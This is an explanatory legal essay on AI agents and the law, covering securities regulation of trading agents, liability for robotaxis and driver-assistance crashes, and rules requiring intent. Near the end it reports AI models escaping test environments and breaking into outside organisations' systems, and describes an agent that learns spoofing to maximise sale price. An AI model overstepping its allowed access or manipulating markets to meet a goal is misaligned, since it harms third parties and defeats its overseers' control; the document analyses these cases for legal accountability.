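US securities rules cover a broker or investment adviser that uses AI agents, because the duties fall on the firm whatever tools it uses. It is unsettled whether the rules also cover a technology company whose agent recommends shares or places orders. Someone who runs an agent to trade with her own money usually has no duty to register, test the agent or supervise it.

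Millions of people can now do that. In May 2026 the brokerage Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents to its trading platform. In late September it started offering built-in agents, which run on OpenAI and Anthropic models, to all of its roughly 29 million customers. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that a customer can type "Buy $200 of Ford stock" or have the agent look for trades overnight. The agent trades from a separate account, and the customer can cap its trades or ask to approve each one. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) notes that an agent connected under the May system can trade only in that account but can see the balances and order history of all the customer's accounts.

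### When is a chatbot an investment adviser?

Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an investment adviser is a person who is paid, is in the business of advising others, and gives advice about securities, such as shares and bonds. An adviser owes its clients a fiduciary duty, so it must act in their best interest and disclose its conflicts of interest. Large advisers generally register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and smaller ones with a state.

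The first automated advisers easily fitted this definition. Companies such as Betterment and Wealthfront ask each client about goals and attitude to risk, and their software picks a mix of funds. They charge for the service and advertise it as investment advice, so they registered. In 2017 the SEC's staff issued guidance confirming that these "robo-advisers" owe the same fiduciary duty as human ones. The guidance covered their questionnaires in detail, because software cannot give suitable advice with too little information about the client.

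A general-purpose chatbot is a harder case. Suppose the student from the earlier examples pays $20 a month for an AI assistant. She tells it that she has $5,000 in savings and a loan at 7% interest, and asks whether to buy shares in a chipmaker. It tells her to put half her savings into them, which is advice about securities. The SEC's staff have long read "compensation" as any economic benefit, so her subscription may count even though it also pays for help with essays. They also consider someone to be in the business of giving advice if they give specific investment advice more than rarely, and a popular chatbot may do so thousands of times a day.

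The definition, read literally, could cover the company behind the assistant. A disclaimer in its terms that it does not give financial advice would be a weak defence, because the definition depends on what the company does. A better defence would be that a firm selling help with everything is not in the business of advising on securities. Vigilant's *SEC Director of IM Discusses AI in Investment Management* (2026) reports that Brian Daly, who runs the SEC's investment management division, acknowledged in February that it was still unsettled whether AI tools give investment advice or require registration. If they do give advice, somebody must also decide who the adviser is. The candidates, according to LexBlog, are the developer, the platform that offers the agent and the firm that licenses it to users.

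The company might also rely on the Act's exclusion for publishers of genuine newspapers or financial publications "of general and regular circulation". In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the SEC had revoked the registration of Christopher Lowe's advisory firm, but he went on publishing investment newsletters. The Supreme Court held that he could, because his commentary was the same for every subscriber. The Court thought Congress had aimed the Act at people who give "personalized advice attuned to a client's concerns".

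An assistant that explains what moves chipmakers' share prices is providing general commentary, much as Lowe's newsletter did. When it tells the student to invest half her savings, it is giving one reader advice based on her finances, so the exclusion probably does not apply. Three justices in *Lowe* would have relied on the First Amendment instead, but even they accepted that the government can license someone who exercises judgment for a particular client.

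A software seller may have to register even if the software's advice is not personalized. In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), a federal appeals court considered a program that told buyers when to trade currency futures. The court held that the seller should have registered as a commodity trading adviser, a similar category under a different statute, because customers were supposed to follow the signals without using their own judgment. Users have even less to decide when an agent also places the trades.

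In 2023 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published an article arguing that general AI models do not fit the adviser rules. A robo-adviser has one purpose and an identifiable company behind it, whereas users decide what a general model is for. If someone asks an agent to "help me get my house in order", investment advice could be one of dozens of steps, divided between several copies of the model. The article also predicted that free models would soon be too numerous to register them all. Under its preferred approach, courts would apply agency law, and a developer that marketed its model as an investment adviser would be more exposed than one that called it an experiment.

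These are good reasons not to register models, but the Act requires people and firms to register. A company that sells an agent to ten million subscribers is easy to find. It could stop the agent from recommending particular shares, or move that service into a registered subsidiary. Cato's argument is stronger for a model that anyone can download free. The developer earns nothing when the student runs it on her laptop, so it probably doesn't meet the definition of an adviser, which requires compensation, and she has no adviser to hold responsible.

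### When does placing orders make a company a broker?

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 defines a broker as someone in the business of "effecting transactions in securities for the account of others". Courts consider whether a company finds investors, recommends trades, handles investors' money or takes part in the transaction, and how it is paid. According to Fintech and Digital Assets' *SEC Staff Issues Statement on Broker-Dealer Registration for Cryptoasset Securities Interfaces* (2026), the SEC has long treated payment that depends on a transaction as a "hallmark" of a broker. The SEC can sue a company that should have registered and did not, and the company's customers may be able to cancel their contracts.

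Suppose the student connects an outside developer's agent to her Robinhood account. Robinhood is a registered broker that holds her money and handles the order, so the developer can argue that it only supplies software. That argument is good if the developer charges a flat monthly fee and the agent follows her instructions, but much weaker if the developer takes $1 for every order and the agent keeps suggesting new ones. Charging by the amount of text a model processes, as Robinhood plans to do for its built-in agents, falls somewhere in between. The bill rises as the agent does more work, including research that doesn't lead to a trade.

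An SEC staff statement of 13 April 2026 gives developers some idea of where the agency sees the limits. It lets certain websites and apps help users prepare trades in crypto asset securities, from wallets the users control, without registering as brokers. They may charge per trade. The relief does not cover providers that recommend investments, hold users' funds, or take or route orders. The law firm Dechert adds that providers may not exercise discretion over transactions.

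An agent that picks shares and buys them does several things the statement does not cover, so its provider cannot count on the staff's relief. Whether the provider is a broker then depends on the ordinary test. The statement is a weak basis for a business anyway. Pillsbury, another law firm, notes that it is non-binding, expires after five years and covers only crypto asset securities.

### What brokerage firms must supervise

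Most US brokerage firms must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that the SEC oversees. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires every member to have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business. FINRA's *GenAI* says the organization's rules are meant to be technologically neutral and apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. If a firm's agent emails a client that a bond cannot lose money, the firm is as responsible for the misleading message as if an employee had written it.

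FINRA's annual oversight report of 9 December 2025 was the first to discuss AI agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA warned that agents may act without human approval, exceed their authority, or reason in so many steps that nobody can reconstruct what happened. It also warned that an agent could make decisions that hurt investors if its reward function, the measure of success it learns to pursue, is badly designed. FINRA suggested that firms consider monitoring what an agent can access, recording its actions, restricting its behaviour and deciding where a human should step in.

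These were only suggestions, which FINRA introduced with "may wish to consider". *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post by Ruppert, the FINRA executive who helps lead its work on AI, includes agents that execute trades in its list of agents that firms are beginning to explore, but adds that the list creates no new requirements. The binding duty is still Rule 3110. A firm could ignore every suggestion without breaking a rule, but if an agent then emptied a client's account, the firm would struggle to persuade FINRA that its supervision was reasonable.

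FINRA's next report, published in December 2026, was more specific. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reports that 25% of member firms now use generative AI, twice the share a year earlier. FINRA's suggested safeguards include keeping agents out of systems for trading, payments and account changes, and giving someone clear authority to shut them down.

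That advice is about agents that firms use themselves. Robinhood's customers bring in outside agents, and Robinhood (2026) warns them that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" these agents and that customers assume all the risk. This position has some support, since Rule 3110 requires a firm to supervise its own staff and business, not its customers' decisions. But the warning cannot reduce Robinhood's own duties, because the Exchange Act voids any agreement to waive compliance with the Act or with FINRA's rules.

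The built-in agents are more difficult for Robinhood because it chooses which models to offer and hosts them. According to Roberts, Robinhood's view is that hosting an agent is not financial advice, and that a customer who follows one might as well have asked the internet or a friend. An important question is whether the agent's suggestion counts as Robinhood's own recommendation. If it does, an SEC rule called Regulation Best Interest requires it to be in the customer's best interest.

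In 2001, FINRA's predecessor said that a broker makes a recommendation when its online tool takes a customer's age, finances and tolerance for risk and then displays particular securities to buy. A built-in agent that does the same seems closer to that tool than to a friend giving advice. Robinhood could argue that another company's model chose the shares, but Robinhood offered the customer that model. There is no recommendation if the customer simply tells the agent to buy $200 of Ford.

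### The market access rule and Knight Capital

The SEC's 2010 market access rule requires a broker's risk controls to include automatic checks that run before an order reaches an exchange. These checks must block orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an obviously wrong price or size, and orders that appear to be duplicates. The broker must review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them. If the student's broker sends her orders through another firm, the duty falls on whichever firm has access to the exchange.

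If she gives her agent $2,000 to invest and a fault makes it send the same $500 order 400 times, the checks should stop nearly all of those orders. But they would not stop the agent from putting the whole $2,000 into a failing company, because an order for shares in a failing company can have a normal price and size.

Knight Capital was the first firm the SEC punished under the rule, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. Its trading made up about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a small mistake in installing software cost the firm more than $460 million.

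In July 2012 Knight updated its router, the program that divided customers' orders and sent them to exchanges. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, and had not retested Power Peg afterward. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one, and nobody checked the work.

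When the market opened on 1 August, customers' orders reached the eighth server and switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders long after the customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold short another $3.15 billion of shares, which it did not own. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the open, staff tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which spread the problem to them.

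Many of these trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order.

Knight settled for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings, according to an SEC announcement reproduced by NYU Law. The SEC did not have to show that anyone at Knight wanted the trades, or even knew about them in time. The SEC called the violations wilful in its order, but explained in a footnote that this means only that a person "knows what he is doing", not that they know they are breaking a rule. The faulty orders also broke short-selling rules, because the software had marked short sales as ordinary ones.

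The rule requires controls that are "reasonably designed" and does not impose strict liability, so a broker with sound controls might avoid a penalty for a freak failure. Knight had little basis for that argument, since a second technician could have found the missing code by checking.

The rule should work at least as well for AI agents. Investigators traced Knight's losses to one server and one old function. They may never be able to explain why a language model sent a particular order, but they would only need to show that the broker had no adequate check between the model and the exchange.

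### What the SEC has decided so far

The SEC has no rule written for AI trading agents. In a May 2026 speech, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, SEC chairman Paul Atkins rejected the idea that AI requires an entirely new regulatory regime. He said that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy" and that the SEC would not dictate which models they use. He also wants to reconsider how the definition of a broker applies to software that trades on blockchains.

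The blog elmerdata.ai points out that this principle settles only the easy case, in which a brokerage builds the agent itself. The principle leaves open who is responsible when a customer connects another company's agent. In June, Foster and Sherman (2026), two Democratic members of Congress, sent Atkins a letter, also signed by five colleagues, asking when an agent's developer must register and whether a broker's duties change when a customer uses someone else's agent. The SEC's regulatory agenda, which Atkins presented in July, included no rule on the subject. The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026) reports that by October Daly was telling investment advisers not to wait for guidance.

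Foster and Sherman also asked the SEC to return to a 2023 proposal on predictive data analytics. It would have required brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in technology that predicts or steers investors' behaviour. For example, a broker that earns money from each trade might use an app that learns which messages make a customer trade more often. Firms objected that the proposal could cover even an ordinary spreadsheet, and the SEC withdrew it in June 2025.

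A narrower version of the proposal might protect Robinhood's customers from a built-in agent that nudged them to trade too much. It would do little about agents from outside developers, because the original proposal applied only to brokers and advisers.

### Trading agents outside registered firms

All of these rules have that limit. FINRA requires the people at a member firm who are mainly responsible for designing its trading algorithms to register and pass an exam. But the student can describe a strategy to an agent in two sentences and leave it running overnight, and nobody has to test the strategy, supervise the agent or keep records of why it traded. The same is true of the ink shop if it lets an agent invest its spare cash. This mattered less until recently because few people outside the industry had the programmers and data to run such a strategy.

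The SEC tried to make more firms that trade their own money register as dealers. Its rule, adopted in February 2024, would have covered some of the largest and most active of these firms, but a federal judge in Texas struck it down that November. The rule exempted anyone with less than $50 million in assets, so it would not have covered the student. EU law goes a little further. Someone who trades only their own money often needs no authorisation, but does need it if they use high-frequency algorithmic trading. That category depends on equipment built for extreme speed, so it would not include a language model running on a laptop.

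The broker's checks still apply to the student's orders, but they look at each customer separately and would not detect many agents making the same mistake. Robinhood told Roberts that more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents by late September, and that agents were transacting on its platform nearly 30 million times a day. That is about 200 times per account, so the figure probably includes more than completed trades. Many of these agents rely on a few models. If a false rumour led 50,000 of them to sell the same small company's shares within a minute, every order could be within its customer's limit. Foster and Sherman warn that such herding could make markets more volatile. Exchanges pause trading in a share whose price moves too far too quickly, whoever is selling, but by then some investors will already have sold at a bad price.

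The laws against fraud and market manipulation apply to everyone, registered or not, but most of them require proof of intent. An agent that trades cryptocurrency from its own wallet may not use a broker, in which case nobody has a duty to check its orders first.

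## Who is the driver when software drives?

US law defines the driver differently for different purposes. Under some federal vehicle standards, the software is the driver of a car with no human controls. Under state traffic laws, the operator may be the software, its owner or whoever switched it on. When a car only assists a human, the human is still the driver, though the carmaker may share the blame for a crash.

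### One set of laws for cars, another for drivers

Federal law regulates the vehicle, and state law regulates the person driving it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for equipment such as brakes and lights, and can order recalls for safety defects. States license drivers, write traffic laws and punish people who break them. This division worked as long as the driver and the car were separate, but in a robotaxi the driver is equipment that the manufacturer built into the car.

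Federal vehicle safety standards and state traffic laws both assumed a human driver. The federal brake standard requires that a car's main brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control", but software has no foot. In California, an officer who stops a speeding driver writes out a notice to appear in court, and the driver signs a promise to appear, which software cannot do.

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, saw a Waymo robotaxi make an illegal U-turn. They stopped the car, found nobody in it and let it go without a ticket (Newsday, 2025). A sergeant explained that officers could leave a parking ticket on a car but could give a ticket for a moving violation only to a human driver or operator.

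### Google's letter to the federal regulator

In November 2015, Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, asked NHTSA how its standards applied to a car with no steering wheel or pedals. The regulations define a driver as the person sitting directly behind the steering controls, so nobody in Google's car met the definition. Google suggested that NHTSA could ignore references to a driver, treat the software as the driver, or treat the left front seat as the driver's seat even if its occupant could not drive.

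In its reply, NHTSA (2016) treated the software as the driver, reasoning that if no occupant can drive the car, the driver is "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". This is consistent with *Amazon v. Perplexity*, in which the Ninth Circuit held that "whoever" in the hacking law does not cover software. The hacking law uses "whoever" to identify someone to punish. Vehicle standards mostly use "driver" to determine where a switch or warning light should go, and the manufacturer has to comply with them whoever the driver is.

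The reply solved only part of Google's problem. It helped with the turn signals, because NHTSA accepted that the software was their "operator". But another standard requires warning lights to be visible to the driver, and NHTSA had no test for whether they were visible to software. The foot brake was a harder problem, because the rule required a foot control and Google's car would not have one. Even if the software could stop the car perfectly well, an agency cannot use an interpretation to change the clear words of a rule. NHTSA told Google that it would need a new rule or an exemption.

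The new rules have taken a long time. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* explains that in 2022 NHTSA amended 13 standards, mainly on protecting people in a crash. The foot brake requirement remained a decade after Google's letter. *US regulator proposes ending manual brake rules for driverless vehicles* (Vimal, 2026) reports that NHTSA proposed in June to drop it for vehicles built only for driverless use. These vehicles would still have to stop within the same distances, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*. Another proposal concerns a tyre information label that must go on the "driver's side", though National Law Review points out that many driverless vehicles have no driver's side.

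In the meantime, companies can apply for exemptions. On 30 July 2026 NHTSA granted one to Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, after finding that its vehicle was as safe overall as one that met the standards. According to Baker Donelson, it was the first such exemption for a self-driving passenger vehicle with no manual controls. The exemption lasts until 31 July 2028 (Federal Register, 2026). Federal law limits such exemptions to 2,500 vehicles a year.

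US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA checks them afterwards. Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, reports that Tesla certified up to 1,000 of its Cybercab robotaxis this way and that NHTSA was investigating by September.

### Who the states treat as the operator

State legislatures have filled the gap in traffic law in different ways. Florida law deems the automated driving system the operator whenever it is engaged, whether or not anyone is in the car. This makes clear that a passenger is not driving, but software cannot pay a fine, so police still need to find a person or company to cite. Arizona also treats the system as the driver but lets police cite the company that put the car on the road. Texas law is more direct and, since 2017, has treated the owner of the driving system as the operator for purposes of traffic-law compliance.

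*California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024), as recorded in AGORA, defines the operator as the person in the driver's seat or, if that seat is empty, the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage". Suppose the student from the earlier examples orders a Waymo robotaxi, gets into the back and taps a button to start the ride. Read literally, the definition might make her the operator. But the car has already driven itself to her door, so the better reading is that Waymo engaged the system.

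Waymo can be an operator on that reading, because California's Vehicle Code counts a company as a person. The San Bruno police therefore had a plausible recipient for their ticket, but no procedure for giving it to a company whose employees were somewhere else.

### California's notices of noncompliance

Since 1 July 2026, a 2024 California statute has allowed an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. According to *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), published by the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the officer may tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming, and then leaves it in the car with the registration papers. The manufacturer must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer believed the car was a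 danger to others and asked for a priority review.

The statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, sets no penalty for the violation, although headlines described this as ticketing driverless cars. Under the statute, a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer may dispute what happened. If the San Bruno U-turn happened today, Waymo would receive a notice and forward it to the DMV, and might hear nothing more, while a human who made the same turn would have to pay a fine.

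A company needs a permit to run driverless cars in California, and a manufacturer that fails to forward a notice on time can lose its permit. More importantly, the DMV can limit a fleet's size and where, how fast and in what weather it drives, under the rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

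The DMV used its power over permits in November 2026. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). To return to those freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. The company also paused freeway rides in other states, where the DMV has no authority.

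This is a much heavier sanction than a traffic fine, and it suits robotaxis better. Waymo's cars share the same software, so a mistake by three of them is good evidence of how the rest would behave, whereas a human driver's mistake is mainly evidence about that driver. Fines also may not matter much to a large company. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Waymo received more than 8,300 parking tickets in San Francisco between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, up from 589 in all of 2024. The fines came to $957,008, or about $115 each. Fleet growth explains some of the increase, but the tickets evidently did not stop Waymo from parking illegally.

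The weakness of the California system is that penalties for companies aren't automatic. A human driver who collects enough tickets loses her licence under a points system, but the DMV has to decide when a company's record is bad enough. The DMV had plenty of warning about freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo paused freeway rides in May over construction zones and described more than a dozen incursions in a federal recall report in June. It later resumed the rides, and the November incidents followed.

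### Stopped school buses and the federal inquiry

NHTSA can also act on a traffic violation, because it can treat bad driving by software as a vehicle defect. An earlier NHTSA investigation of Waymo began in May 2024 with 22 reports, 17 of them about collisions, and ended 14 months later without further action after two recalls, according to Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025).

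The more serious inquiry concerns school buses. State laws generally require drivers to stop for a bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating after a media report that a Waymo car in Georgia had driven around a stopped bus. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought there had very likely been other incidents.

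The school district in Austin, Texas, soon supplied evidence from its bus cameras that Waymo's cars were illegally passing school buses. Waymo announced a software recall on 5 December. Such a recall doesn't take cars off the road, and Waymo had already updated the software in all the recalled cars by 17 November, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company thought the update was enough and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service around schools.

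The update did not stop the incidents. By late January 2026 the Austin district had documented 23, and Education Week (2026) reports that they continued after the recall of about 3,000 vehicles. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which can make recommendations but cannot order a recall, opened its own inquiry on 23 January. On the same day a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA opened another investigation.

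One of the Austin incidents shows how hard it can be to say who was driving. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how, on the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus that had its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car stopped, and its software sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car then drove past the bus while children were still boarding. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

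The software had stopped correctly, and a human assistant had given it the wrong answer. But the assistant did not steer or brake, and may have seen the street only through the car's cameras. Texas law makes the owner of the system the operator, so there is no need to decide whether the software or the assistant was driving. If Waymo owns both the software and the process for asking a human, a traffic ticket does not depend on which of them failed. Preventing the next incident does, because better software will not help much if the car follows bad advice.

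The recall had not resolved the matter when the NTSB described the incident in March 2026. The agency was still trying to determine the probable cause and intended to recommend changes. Waymo's recalls over freeways have a similar history. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that Waymo issued two more in November, one over closed lanes and the other over places where people direct traffic by hand.

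### When the human is still the driver

Most cars that can steer themselves are not legally driverless. California's statute excludes systems that help with steering or braking but need a human to control or monitor the car. Tesla's Autopilot is one such system. It can keep a car in its lane and at a set speed, but Tesla tells drivers to pay attention and be ready to take over.

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Her family and Angulo settled with McGee and sued Tesla.

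Tesla argued in *Benavides v. Tesla* that the driver, McGee, was solely to blame. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and he admitted he was not watching the road. The plaintiffs answered that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, did too little to keep them attentive, and encouraged them to trust it too much.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million. Tesla's share was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, for a total of about $243 million. Tesla said after the trial that it would appeal. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026.

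The jury could hold Tesla liable without finding that Autopilot was the driver. McGee was driving, and he received most of the blame. Tesla was liable for its own conduct in designing and selling the system, under product liability rules that would also apply to a faulty brake. A carmaker therefore cannot use the driver's fault as a complete defence if it could foresee that he would stop watching. This matters financially because the punitive damages leave Tesla owing far more than its third of the compensation.

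The rule is also hard on the human driver, because driver assistance takes over the work that keeps her alert, while the law still requires her to react as though she had been doing that work herself. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the US to strengthen the warnings meant to keep drivers attentive. Better warnings help, but someone who has watched a car steer correctly for an hour may still be slow to notice when it makes a mistake.

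### Britain's answer

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to settle who is responsible for a self-driving car before it reaches the road. The government may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a human monitoring it. The safety standard must be at least that of a careful and competent human driver. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives.

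Suppose the student rents an authorised car in Manchester and sits in the driver's seat with the self-driving feature on. The Act calls her the "user-in-charge". If the car runs a red light, she has not committed an offence, because the Act gives her immunity for the way the car drives itself. She is still responsible for other things, such as insurance and making sure children wear seat belts. If the car signals her to take over, she must do so within the time allowed, after which she is an ordinary driver again. A robotaxi with no user-in-charge needs a licensed operator to oversee the journey.

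As in California, the regulator deals with the red light through the company's permission to operate, rather than by transferring the student's criminal liability to the company. The regulator can demand changes, impose a fine, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Managers can also face criminal charges if the company hides safety information or gives false information. This is a sensible addition because the regulator depends heavily on the company's data.

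McGee would have had no immunity under this Act, because a car that needs constant supervision does not qualify as self-driving. The Act also creates offences for marketing that could make people think a car can drive itself when it can't. These offences address one of the complaints against Tesla, and they don't require a crash. Most of the system is still in preparation, and the government has been aiming to have all of it in place in the second half of 2027.

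The British approach is clearer than the American one for the person in the driving seat, because she does not have to know which state she is in or wait for a jury to divide the fault. It is less clear at the handover, when she must take back control. A user-in-charge may lawfully stop watching the road, so if she gets only a few seconds' warning, her immunity may end before she understands what is happening.

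### Why driving got an answer first

Buying ink requires no licence, so a developer could release a shopping assistant without first settling who counted as the buyer. If a dispute arose, a court could look to the office that owned the payment card. Google could not sell a car without pedals so freely, because the brake standard required a foot control. Companies that wanted driverless cars needed the rules to change, which gave them a reason to ask regulators and legislatures who counted as the driver.

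Regulators had the means to enforce a rule about who counts as the driver of a robotaxi. A robotaxi has a number plate, its owner is easy to find, and police officers can watch what it does while bus cameras record it. NHTSA and the state motor vehicle departments already had decades of experience with recalls and licences. An AI agent that posts a false review or sells shares from somebody's laptop may leave no public sign of who set it up, and often no agency has approved it in advance.

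The question of who was driving was also unusually narrow, because traffic laws mostly forbid acts, such as passing a stopped school bus, regardless of the driver's intent. Once Texas had named the owner as operator, an officer needed only the bus camera's recording to show a violation. Fraud requires intent, so a legislature that named an AI agent's owner as its operator would still have to specify whose intent counted.

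## Can an agent's act break a rule that requires intent?

An agent's act often can't break such a rule unless a human had the required intent. Many rules apply only to someone who meant to do the forbidden thing, or at least knew about it, and the law does not recognise a guilty mind in software. If an AI agent does something that nobody intended or foresaw, there may be no offender, even if a person who did the same thing would go to prison.

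US statutes distinguish several states of mind. Suppose the ink shop's agent deletes a rival's customer list. The shop acted intentionally if deleting the list was its aim, and knowingly if it was practically certain that the agent would delete it. It acted recklessly if it saw a serious risk of deletion and ignored it without good reason, and negligently if it missed a risk that a careful business would have noticed. Under a strict liability rule, the shop is liable whatever its state of mind, even if it took every precaution.

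Companies have no minds either, but the law can attribute their employees' intent to them. Under US federal law, a company is generally guilty of a crime that an employee commits on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. If a clerk deletes the rival's list to help the shop, the clerk's intent counts as the shop's. If the shop replaces the clerk with an agent, there may be no intent to attribute to the shop. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (*Law-Following AI*, 2025) expect agents to become more capable of acts that would be illegal if humans performed them. A firm could then reduce its exposure to criminal law by automating a job, without making the job any less harmful.

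### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) explains that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their hacking skills and closed off the test environment except for one link to the outside. The models got out and took about 17,000 actions in under two days, with little or no human direction. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the models broke in to obtain information they needed for a task.

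Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that its models had entered three other organisations' systems, as PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports. It had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In one case, a model attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026).

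Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on OpenAI's incidents would make them read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". But *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) also quotes Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, who would not bring charges under the federal hacking law, the CFAA, as it stands.

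That law requires access that was both intentional and unauthorised. Access is easier to establish here than it was in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, because the companies were running the agents for their own purposes, with no customer involved. Intent is harder to establish. Johnson explains that, under Justice Department policy, prosecutors should be ready to show that the accused knew, at the time of the break-in, why the access was not allowed. No human at either company had told the models to attack an outsider, and Anthropic's staff apparently thought the models were offline.

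Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted in the same article, thinks that this excuse works only once, because after several incidents every developer knows what its agents can do. That is a good argument about risk, but it does not quite prove intent, since a developer may know that agents sometimes escape from tests without knowing that one is inside a particular company's computer today.

Prosecutors also choose which cases to bring. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) argues that the lack of serious damage makes charges less likely, and quotes a suggestion that the Justice Department might have been keener to prosecute if the agents had belonged to a Chinese company. A prosecution would not be much easier under British law, because the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires the offender to know that the access is unauthorised.

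### Why the Morris worm is a poor match

People who favour charges often point to Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student. In 1988 he released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, to demonstrate weaknesses in network security. According to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted it to spread quietly and use little computing time. He badly underestimated how often it would copy itself, and computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres. A friend helped him send an anonymous warning, but the network was too clogged to deliver it in time. A jury convicted him, and he received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

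Like the models in 2026, the worm did things Morris had not foreseen, and no human was guiding it. On appeal, he argued that the government had to prove he meant to cause the damage. The court held instead that "intentionally" applied only to the access. Morris had plainly intended the access, because he had designed the worm to enter computers where he had no account, partly by guessing passwords.

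OpenAI intended its models to break into test systems, not Hugging Face, so the comparison fails on the one point for which the court required intent. The judgment also helps the AI companies, because it quotes a Senate report explaining that Congress did not want to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. Cohen and colleagues cite a second case, *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), in which a carmaker's remote software update allegedly damaged a car. That comparison has the same weakness, because Porsche meant to send the update to the car.

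*Morris* would be a much better precedent against someone who releases an agent to break into strangers' computers and lets it pick the victims. Morris was convicted even though he did not know which computers his worm would reach.

### An agent that teaches itself to deceive the market

Suppose a trading firm tells an agent to sell some rarely traded shares for as much as possible. The price is $10. The agent places an order to buy 50,000 shares, and other traders take this as a sign of demand and raise their bids. The agent sells 2,000 shares at $10.10, then cancels the buy order. This is called spoofing. Nobody taught the agent to do it; it had tried many patterns of orders and repeated the profitable ones. In a 2020 simulation by Takanobu Mizuta, a trading program found that market manipulation was its best strategy, although he had not designed it to manipulate anything.

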